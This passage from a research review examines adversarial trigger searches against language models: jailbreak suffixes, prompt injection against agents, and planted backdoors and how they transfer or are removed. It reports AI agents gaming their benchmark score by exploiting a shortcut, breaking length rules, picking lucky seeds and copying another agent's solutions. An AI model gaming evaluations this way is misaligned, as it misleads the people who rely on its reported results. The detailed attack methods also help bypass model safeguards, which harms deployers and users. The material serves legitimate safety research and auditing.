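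The researchers saw no fundamentally new algorithm, and agents seem to behave similarly on other tasks. In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had agents design methods for six machine-learning tasks, such as image classification and forecasting, and compared them with 327 human entries. Nearly half of the agents' methods had the same main design choices as a human entry, and 96.8% fitted within a framework built from human methods. That figure somewhat overstates the lack of novelty, because a method still counted as fitting the framework if it used a new choice for an existing component.

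Agents don't always beat conventional tuning. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on training a small language model. When both could only adjust the same 14 settings, conventional tuners clearly won, and some of the AI methods did worse than random search. An agent running on Opus 4.6 that could edit the code came within 0.0002 of the best conventional tuner's result, a gap much smaller than the variation between runs. A hybrid in which Opus 4.6 chose the settings for 30% of the trials and a conventional tuner chose the rest did best.

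This suggests why the agents did so well in *Claudini*. Optuna could only adjust the settings of one method at a time, while the agents could merge methods. Letting Optuna tune the merged method might lower the loss further.

The budget of 10¹⁷ FLOPs covers only the final search, not developing or tuning the method. That extra work makes sense for someone who plans to run many searches, but less so for an auditor with a single model to check, who would do better to start from published settings.

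### Gaming the score

The agents chose their methods by training loss, so some of the apparent improvement may come from luck on the training targets. The researchers checked for this using new random targets on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B.

| Source of the method | Training loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
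| GPT-5.5, with a shortcut | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| I-GCG's gradient scaling, tuned by Optuna | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| I-GCG's gradient scaling, default settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |

The held-out targets may be slightly harder, since even the method with default settings did a little worse on them. But the loss roughly doubled for the methods from GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1, while the methods from Claude and Kimi got worse by much less. GLM-5.1's method was close to the tuned version of I-GCG on the training targets but well behind it on the held-out ones.

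Claude developed its two top methods on Qwen2.5-7B, where their advantage was large. Its methods also worked on two models it hadn't used during development. On those models, the better of the top two had losses of 0.67 and 0.40, compared with 1.86 and 2.01 for tuned I-GCG. On Llama-2-7B, however, both top methods were slightly worse than GCG with default settings.

Held-out targets can't catch every problem, and GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that they missed. Within eight attempts, the agent noticed that the phrase was longer than the target, so the search could start from a phrase that already contained the target. The model then only had to repeat part of its input. The shortcut works equally well for any new target, so the held-out loss was just 0.04. The researchers excluded this method from the main comparison and told the agent to stop using the shortcut.

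Claude gamed the score in a separate run on another model. After about 95 versions, it began using longer phrases than the rules allowed, looking for lucky random seeds, and starting each search from the previous search's final phrase. The last trick lowered the training loss to 0.028 because each search built on the computation spent on earlier ones, but it didn't help on a held-out target.

In another run, an agent noticed that Claude was using the same GPUs, looked up Claude's current solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

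A comparison at equal compute has to use the same phrase length, starting phrase and random seeds for every method, as well as the same FLOPs limit. Someone should also read the code of any method that does surprisingly well.

### Do random targets give a fair ranking?

Random targets make it easier to isolate the effect of the search algorithm, because the model has no natural tendency to write them. But they are unrealistic, since nobody plants a trigger to make a model write ten random tokens, and some methods depend on the target being ordinary text.

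REINFORCE greatly improved GCG when a judge scored the model's answers, but it came near the bottom in *Claudini*, with a mean loss of about 16. *Claudini* replaced the judge with the share of target tokens that the model wrote in the right place. A model almost never writes a random target token in the right place by chance, so nearly every answer scores zero and there is little to guide the search.

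BEAST has a similar problem. It builds phrases from likely continuations, which does not particularly favor phrases that lead to random tokens. On Qwen2.5-7B its loss was 12.74, worse than the 11.9 a model would get by giving all of about 150,000 tokens the same probability.

*Claudini* notes that a method with a poor rank isn't necessarily weak, because it may rely on features that don't work with random tokens.

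Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark is a useful check because its targets are natural text, the opening words of an answer. They gave each of 14 methods 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs per search on four models with 8 to 26 billion parameters. For each search, they ranked the methods by the lowest loss reached.

MAC did better than GCG in both benchmarks, while GBDA, PEZ and BEAST did poorly. BEAST's result with natural text is hard to interpret, though, because some of the beam searches stopped after using less than a tenth of their budget. *Claudini* restarted BEAST until the budget ran out, and BEAST still did poorly.

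The benchmarks differ more on methods that don't use gradients. With natural targets, RAL, which replaces the gradient with random numbers, had an average rank of about 5, close to GCG's 4.5. Every gradient-free method in *Claudini* had a mean loss above 10. Those methods use different algorithms from RAL, so the targets may not be the only reason for the gap. But random proposals probably hurt performance less when many phrases can produce the target, as is likely for natural text.

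PAL, a variant of GCG with small changes to how it samples candidates, ranked first on natural targets, with an average rank of about 3. GCG++, from the same paper, did worse than GCG in *Claudini*. Ben-Tov and Sharif estimate that a difference in average rank must be about 1.5 to be statistically reliable. PAL's lead over GCG is just above that threshold, while MAC's lead of about one rank is below it.

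In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests, methods that ranked better on loss also tended to rank better at changing the model's behaviour, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The result was similar for text-embedding models used in search engines. It is therefore reasonable to choose a method by its loss when any working phrase will do. Neither benchmark tests whether a method recovers a planted phrase, and the Trojan Detection Challenge showed that a low loss can be a poor guide to that.

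### Many short searches or one long one

A fixed compute budget can cover one long search or several short ones. Suppose a 500-step search succeeds 40% of the time. Ten 50-step searches match that if each succeeds 5% of the time, because the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Short searches are therefore better if most of the progress comes early and long searches tend to get stuck.

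*Breadth Beats Depth* tests a method called BOSS, which spreads 500 GCG steps over several searches to find a universal trigger:

1. Run ten searches of 30 steps each.
2. Choose the four most promising phrases.
3. Continue each of them for another 50 steps.
4. Choose the best of the 14 phrases from both rounds.

For each phrase, BOSS counts how many of the 20 training prompts have a loss below a threshold, and keeps only the phrases whose counts are close to the highest. It then ranks those by a combination of the average loss and the loss on the hardest half of the prompts. This prevents a phrase from winning just because it does extremely well on a few easy prompts.

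On Llama-2-7B-Chat, BOSS raised GCG's attack success rate on 200 test prompts from 43.7% to 78.7%. It also raised the rate of I-GCG, in the version by Xiaojun Jia and colleagues, from 29.8% to 66.8%. I-GCG is supposed to improve on GCG, so its lower starting rate suggests that the I-GCG baseline may have been poorly tuned.

When BOSS used average loss for the first selection and its special criteria only for the last, GCG's success rate fell to 65.2%. With the criteria only in the first selection, it was 55.0%. Without a test that uses average loss for both, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from running more short searches and how much comes from the criteria.

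With the total fixed at 500 steps, running more initial searches didn't always improve results on other models. Those results often peaked at around ten searches and didn't improve steadily up to that point.

BOSS also cut the time for a GCG search from 471 minutes to 195, although both methods should use about the same number of FLOPs. Its ten searches of 30 steps and four of 50 add up to 500 steps, the same as the single long search. The paper attributes the speedup to the staged structure, but that doesn't explain why the same number of steps would take less than half the time. Running the short searches in parallel could reduce the running time, but not the computation.

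BOSS also did better in a second test, with searches on Yi-1.5-9B-Chat. But according to the table's caption, all the standard deviations are placeholders, so the results need confirmation.

The agents in *Claudini* instead ran fewer searches for longer. ADC normally runs 16 searches at once, and Claude and Kimi independently reduced this, Claude to six and Kimi to eight. With six, each search gets about 2.7 times as many steps from the same budget. ADC needs thousands of steps to narrow its mixtures, so short runs may end before it reaches a useful phrase, while GCG has a real phrase to return after every step. The best number of searches probably depends on the method, and a few trial runs would show whether the loss is still falling when a short search ends.

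### Where to put the phrase

Most searches put the phrase at the end of the prompt. In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is the best place. For each of 50 prompts, they inserted five tokens at every possible position in turn and ran GCG for 100 steps on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The position with the lowest final loss varied from prompt to prompt but was never the end.

This result is weaker than it sounds because the end was compared with many other positions. If each prompt had 15 equally good positions, the end would come out best in about three of 50 prompts on average, and there would be about a 3% chance that it never did. The experiment shows that the end isn't generally the best position, but it's weaker evidence that the end is worse than a typical one.

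Testing every position takes too much computation. Running 100 steps at each of 15 positions would take as many steps as three full GCG runs. SlotGCG puts one test token in every position and measures the model's attention to each just before it answers. It then distributes the phrase's tokens among the positions that receive the most attention. This takes about 0.2 seconds, and Jeong and colleagues report an average success rate 14% higher than with the GCG-based methods alone.

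SlotGCG did badly in *Claudini*, with a mean loss of about 11.2, but this result is weak evidence about the effect of token placement. The benchmark requires one continuous phrase, so the researchers filled half of it with fixed random tokens and let SlotGCG place its own tokens among them. SlotGCG could therefore optimise only about half of the phrase, while GCG could optimise all of it.

*Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) makes a simpler comparison. It uses GCG to find phrases to place at either the start or the end of the prompt for 100 requests.

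| Model | Success at the start | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35% | 40% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 91% |

The end of the prompt was the better position on four of the five models, though only slightly on two of them. The start was clearly better on Qwen. Moving a finished phrase sometimes helped as well. When Eddoubi and colleagues tried the phrases optimised for the start of the prompt in both positions, the share that worked in at least one position rose from 83% to 99% on Vicuna and from 71% to 80% on Mistral. This takes only one more test per phrase, so it's worth trying before running another search.

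They also found that successful phrases at the start received less attention than the request in most layers. SlotGCG's attention score, which uses only the upper half of the layers, may therefore miss good positions near the start.

Putting the phrase after the prompt has the practical advantage of saving computation. A language model processes text from left to right, so it can store its calculations for the prompt and reuse them for all 512 candidate phrases. If the phrase comes first, the model has to process the whole prompt again for every candidate. The FLOPs rule in *Claudini* counts every token in every pass, so it doesn't include this saving, which could be large for a long prompt.

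## Whether triggers transfer to other prompts and models

Even a fast search has to be repeated for every new prompt and model unless the phrases it finds also work on them. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of transfer. A phrase transfers across prompts if it works on the same model with prompts that the search didn't use, and across models if it works on a model that the search didn't use.

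If a trigger phrase transfers across prompts, one search can produce a phrase that works on many inputs. A universal search over 25 prompts takes about as much computation as 25 separate searches, so it saves computation only when the phrase is reused on additional prompts. If a phrase optimised on a single prompt also worked on the other 24, it would save 96% of the computation.

Transfer across models could save much more computation. A standard GCG run tests 256,000 phrases, while trying a known phrase on another model requires generating only one answer per prompt. An auditor could keep a list of known phrases and try them all on each new model. Transfer would also make white-box searches useful for testing closed models, because GCG needs gradients but the phrase it finds can be entered as ordinary text.

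### The 2023 claim of wide transfer

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the paper that introduced GCG, reported that its phrases worked on many models. Zou and colleagues optimised two phrases on 25 harmful requests and two sizes of Vicuna, an open chat model. For a third phrase, they added two sizes of Guanaco, another open model. They tested the phrases on both open and commercial models with 388 new requests.

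| Phrase | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna phrases | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco phrase | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of several phrases | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The highest rates come from the last row, which counts a request as a success if at least one phrase works. This can make the phrases look more reliable than they are. Three phrases that each work 40% of the time would together score 78% if their successes were independent. The main results for open models, some of them close to 100%, are also the best of three phrases rather than the average.

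The paper suggests that GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. In image recognition, attacks often transfer well between a model and a copy trained on its outputs. If this explanation is right, the results are better evidence about ChatGPT and models trained on its answers than about language models in general. The paper proposes building similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether transfer to those models improves.

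### A test on 13 open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested how reliable this transfer is in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They used GCG to optimise three phrases for each of the same three groups of source models (Vicuna-7B alone, both sizes of Vicuna, and both sizes of Vicuna and Guanaco). Each search used 25 varied requests and ran for up to 24 hours.

They measured success as the gain over using no phrase:

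$$\Delta = \max(0,\ \text{success rate with the phrase} - \text{success rate without it}).$$

The subtraction matters because some models comply with harmful requests anyway. Without any trigger phrase, Koala-7B gave harmful answers to 32% of the requests in one test set. Meade and colleagues also averaged the gain over the three phrases instead of reporting the best one, and used a trained classifier, Llama-Guard, to judge the answers.

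The main test was lenient in one way, because it tried the phrases on a new model with the same 25 requests used in the search.

Even so, transfer was inconsistent. The phrases from the two Vicuna-only groups had some effect on Guanaco-7B, and those from two of the three groups had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat. But the mean gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β. Since the gain can't be negative, none of the phrases raised the success rate on those models.

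Those three models all went through preference optimisation, a group of training methods that includes RLHF. Six of the 13 models had this kind of safety training, two each from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling families. Phrases transferred more often to the other seven. However, OpenChat-3.5-7B resisted transfer without preference optimisation, so the training method can't be the whole explanation.

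Meade and colleagues then searched for triggers directly on the six preference-optimised models, using each one alone and three pairs of them. No phrase optimised on other models worked on either size of Llama 2, and phrases didn't transfer between its 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions.

The failure to transfer between the two sizes of Llama 2 is weaker evidence than it seems. Some of the phrases barely worked on the model they were optimised on, so their failure on the other model is little evidence about transfer. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, phrases optimised on that model had a mean gain of 4%, or one request in 25. Two of the three phrases failed on every request, so the third must have worked on three requests.

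GCG did much better on Llama-2-7B-Chat in the experiments described earlier, which counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. Llama-Guard's stricter standard probably accounts for part of the difference, and the more varied requests may account for some of the rest.

Meade and colleagues claim that GCG doesn't find transferable phrases reliably (in most runs) and that its phrases don't transfer consistently (to most other models). They stress that they aren't ruling out the existence of transferable phrases. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. The two papers are compatible, since the 2023 results show that some phrases transfer to some models, and the later test shows that a searcher can't count on transfer.

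### Transfer to new prompts

Triggers transfer across prompts much more often than across models. Meade and colleagues took phrases optimised on models that had learned safety only from example answers, and tested them on 25 new requests and four other sets of harmful requests. On all four models they highlight, the gain was larger on the 25 new requests than on the 25 used in the search. The phrases also worked on topics outside the search, although less well on one of the sets. All the requests were of similar length, and transfer to longer ones might be harder.

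In these experiments, the researchers also tested an imitation of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which they made by training a base model on conversations containing Llama-2's answers. Without a trigger phrase, the imitation gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of requests on average, but GCG found effective phrases within the first few steps. The imitation had therefore learned Llama-2's refusals without its resistance to triggers. This complicates the explanation for the transfer from Vicuna to GPT-3.5, since an imitation can have weaknesses that the original lacks.

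Phrases optimised on a single prompt can also work on others. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) tested such phrases on unrelated prompts with Mistral-7B, and they worked 51.3% of the time. The topic of the original prompt and the loss reached in the search made little difference. This suggests that the phrases share some general effect. But Mistral may just be easy to disrupt, like two of the models in the backdoor competition. Comparing the phrases with random tokens would help to separate these explanations.

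Ball and colleagues found that phrases transferred across prompts far more often on Qwen2.5-3B than on Llama-3.2-1B. Some prompts were vulnerable to many phrases, and certain phrases transferred widely. A few phrases failed on the prompt they were optimised for but worked on others, so a search that tests a phrase only on its own prompt can discard a useful one.

This kind of transfer also occurs outside refusals. *FlipJev* (2026) studies decision models whose task depends on the question in the input. It found a universal phrase for each of nine datasets and tested each phrase on 20 documents from each of the other eight, without further search. A phrase found on scientific papers, with a question about computer science, changed the decision on nine of the 20 documents (45%) from the European Court of Human Rights. The sample was small, but both the text and the question differed from those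 used to find the phrase.

### Tests on newer models

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr tested whether triggers transfer between models acting as AI agents. They used GCG to optimise tokens around an instruction hidden in material that the agent reads, such as an email. They ran the search on Qwen3-4B and tried the results on seven other models. The tests used 20 pairs of tasks for which the search had succeeded on Qwen3-4B, which excluded phrases that had never worked.

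| Model | Phrases for one task | Universal phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The phrases kept much of their effect on other Qwen models, even one with almost 60 times as many parameters. They lost nearly all of it on models from other developers, though Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception.

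These rates include any success the hidden instruction would have had without the optimised tokens. On Qwen3-4B, a plain instruction succeeded about 25% of the time in one of the four test environments and about 20% in another. Some of the apparent transfer to the larger Qwen models may therefore come from the instruction. Measuring the gain from adding the optimised tokens, as Meade and colleagues did, would show how much.

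Attacks may transfer poorly even between models from the same developer. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) describes attacks evolved against each of four generations of Google's Gemma models. They succeeded 12.3% to 33.7% of the time on the generation they were evolved against, but only 1.4% to 7.9% on the others. These attacks were whole prompts rather than short token phrases, so the comparison with GCG is indirect.

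The first version of the Gemma paper reported much higher transfer because it counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. By that measure, attacks from other generations succeeded 44% to 46% of the time on Gemma 3. Counting only harmful answers lowered the range to between 4.5% and 6.7%, since most of the other answers were harmless.

### The shift away from refusal

The most detailed explanation of transfer involves the refusal direction, a direction in a model's activations associated with refusing requests. Researchers estimate it by subtracting the average activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful ones. Call this vector $v$. If $a_i$ is the model's activation vector at the end of prompt $i$, and $a_{ij}$ is the same vector after adding phrase $j$, then Ball and colleagues define the phrase's push as

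$$\Delta_{ij} = a_i \cdot v - a_{ij} \cdot v.$$

For example, if a prompt scores 10 along the refusal direction and adding a phrase lowers this to 4, the push is 6. They also measured how strongly the prompt pointed towards refusal without the phrase, and how far the phrase moved the activations in all other directions.

To see which of these mattered, they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 prompts for each of four models, producing 10,000 phrases per model. They tested each phrase on the other 99 prompts, which gave 990,000 combinations of phrase and prompt per model, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the odds that a combination succeeds.

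| Feature | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt's initial refusal score | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
| Push away from refusal | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Movement in other directions | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained by the features | 68.8% | 49.5% | 59.2% | 19.4% |

Each coefficient gives the change in the log-odds of success when a feature rises by one standard deviation. On Qwen, the coefficient for the push is 3.05, so a push one standard deviation larger multiplies the odds of success by about 21. If a typical phrase has a 5% chance of working on a prompt, that increase would raise the chance to about 53%.

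The push was the strongest feature on every model except Vicuna, where the prompt's initial refusal score mattered more. That score's effect wasn't statistically significant on Llama 3.2. Movement in other directions mattered less, and the sign of its effect varied between models.

In a separate test, Ball and colleagues found that how similar two prompts were in meaning explained at most 4.8% of the variation in transfer between them. This fits with the Mistral results, in which the topics of the prompts hardly mattered.

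The statistics are convincing about what successful phrases do, but less informative about why they transfer. Ball and colleagues measured the push on the prompt where they were testing the phrase. This describes an intermediate step toward success, but doesn't explain why tokens chosen for one prompt produce a large push on another. The account also applies only to refusals, and would need changes to explain triggers that alter a classifier's label or produce a fixed string.

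### Shared representations

Transfer across models needs a further explanation, because each model has its own activations and refusal direction. Different models may organise the same prompts in similar ways, so that a phrase has a similar effect on each of them. Wertheizer and colleagues tested this with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether prompts that are close together in one model's activations are also close together in another's. A score of 1 means the arrangements match, and a score near 0 means they have little in common.

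Within model families, CKA predicted transfer with a rank correlation of 0.91. Across families, the correlation was −0.34, so phrases tended to transfer less between models that were more alike. Three other measures of similarity showed the same reversal. This seriously weakens the idea that similar representations explain transfer in general. Even within families, models with more similar representations may also share more of their training data and methods, which could cause the transfer instead.

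CKA also has the same value in both directions, so it can't by itself explain why transfer is stronger in one direction than the other. Ball and colleagues found that phrases from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than phrases from Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. A simpler explanation is that Llama 3.2 is harder to influence, so a phrase strong enough to work there is more likely to work on Qwen too.

Wertheizer and colleagues then built a defence from this idea. They trained models to move their activations for harmful prompts away from those of another model, using 30 harmful prompts and no trigger phrases. On Mistral, the success rate for 2,000 attacks from 20 source models fell from 36% to 1.1%. Transfer between prompts fell from 51.3% to 1.8%.

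The training also included other goals, such as moving harmful prompts towards refusal, so that result is weaker support for the explanation than it appears. Transfer also fell to zero in a version trained with every goal except reducing similarity. That version had a CKA score of 0.58 for harmful prompts, compared with 0.28 for the full defence, so a model can stop transfer while remaining fairly similar to another model. The similarity goal was still useful, because the version without it refused far more harmless requests.

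### An older account based on meaning

Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, proposed a different geometric explanation, in which a trigger acts like a summary of the text it is meant to produce. Its tokens look like nonsense to a person, but the model's representation of them is close to that of the intended text, and the model continues as it would after a passage on the same subject. If two models represent the tokens similarly, the trigger should work on both.

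To test this, they averaged GPT-2's final-layer vectors for each of several triggers and for sentences on various topics. They then reduced the vectors from 768 dimensions to between 3 and 250 and compared the distances between them. On average, the triggers were closest to the text they were meant to produce. One trigger also worked unchanged on another model, OPT-350M.

The evidence is thin because it comes from triggers for only three topics. These triggers contained ordinary words about their topics, which could explain why they were close to text on the same subject. Two of them were close to sentences on both sides of the issue, and the model didn't consistently produce the intended side. Subhash and colleagues warn that reducing the vectors to fewer dimensions may give an incomplete picture.

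This account also doesn't fit phrases that stop a model from refusing requests on many unrelated topics, because one short phrase can't summarize all those answers. A more natural explanation is that these phrases shift the model away from refusal in general. Closeness in meaning may still explain triggers that steer a model towards one subject.

### Why planted triggers are different

A planted trigger shouldn't transfer to a model that wasn't trained on the poisoned data, however similar its architecture. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained models to write "MY NAME IS BOB" after the words "Toska Meraki Tartle". The connection between the two phrases is arbitrary and exists only because training put it in the weights.

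A trigger can still transfer between models if two developers train on the same poisoned web pages or build their models from the same poisoned original. It can also transfer if its ordinary meaning affects any model, as with an instruction to write at length.

An auditor can try a suspicious phrase on several unrelated clean models. If it works on them too, it probably exploits a common weakness rather than a backdoor. If it works only on the suspect model, that is weak evidence of a backdoor, because many triggers found by search don't transfer either.

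Planted triggers can, however, pass from a poisoned model to versions fine-tuned from it. Bouger and colleagues studied six models with eight backdoors, each with a trigger of three uncommon words. The planted behaviours included switching to French, writing in capitals and describing something negative. As a control, they trained poisoned models for 20 more steps on clean, ordinary web text (about 84 million tokens), and the backdoors remained as effective as before. Longer or different training might weaken them, but briefly fine-tuning a public model may not remove a backdoor.

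Training a model to ignore one trigger sometimes disabled others too. In this training, 1% of the examples contained the trigger, followed by the normal continuation. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the trigger for German also disabled the one for French, as did removing either of the triggers that changed capitalisation. Removing the "Bob" trigger hardly affected the French one.

Whether removing one backdoor also disables another seems to depend on how similarly the two removals change the model's activations. The other backdoor stopped working when the changes were nearly the same. In the four Llama and Qwen models, the more the changes differed, the more often the other backdoor still worked, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.95. However, all the triggers were three strange words in a row, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any such sequence, and an attacker's trigger might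 look quite different.

Triggers may transfer less well between a model and a fine-tuned version of it. *Snare* (2026) reports much weaker transfer when the second version had a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of the original ones. But the paper is about a defence, and the adapter may be part of it, so ordinary fine-tuning might reduce transfer less.

### Reusing the search method

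A search algorithm can transfer to other models even when the phrases it finds don't. The agent-designed methods in *Claudini*, for example, worked on models that the agents hadn't used, but each model still needed a new search. Reusing a method therefore saves development work but doesn't avoid the computation needed to run it.

Rando and Vaiter (2026), in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, looked for sequences of 100 tokens that make a model produce a harmful answer with no request in the prompt. (This is Marco Rando, not the Rando who organised the backdoor competition.) Like the competition's winners, they used random search, but they scored each sequence by how likely it made the target answer. With the same settings and a limit of 100,000 tests, the search succeeded on 52% of 50 targets for Gemma-7B, 62% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and 90% for Mistral-7B.

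These rates are somewhat inflated because a judge looked at answers from throughout each search and counted the best one. The same simple method still worked on four models from different developers. Rando and Vaiter didn't test whether a sequence found on one model worked on another, so their results are evidence only that the algorithm transfers.

The sequences also need a new search for each target, whereas a universal phrase can be reused across prompts. The input contains no request, so the sequence has to determine the subject of the answer as well as stop the model from refusing. The models assigned the sequences far lower probabilities than ordinary text. Changing a single token usually had little effect on the loss, so the sequences seem to depend on many tokens together, unlike the planted triggers that still worked when most of their tokens were missing.
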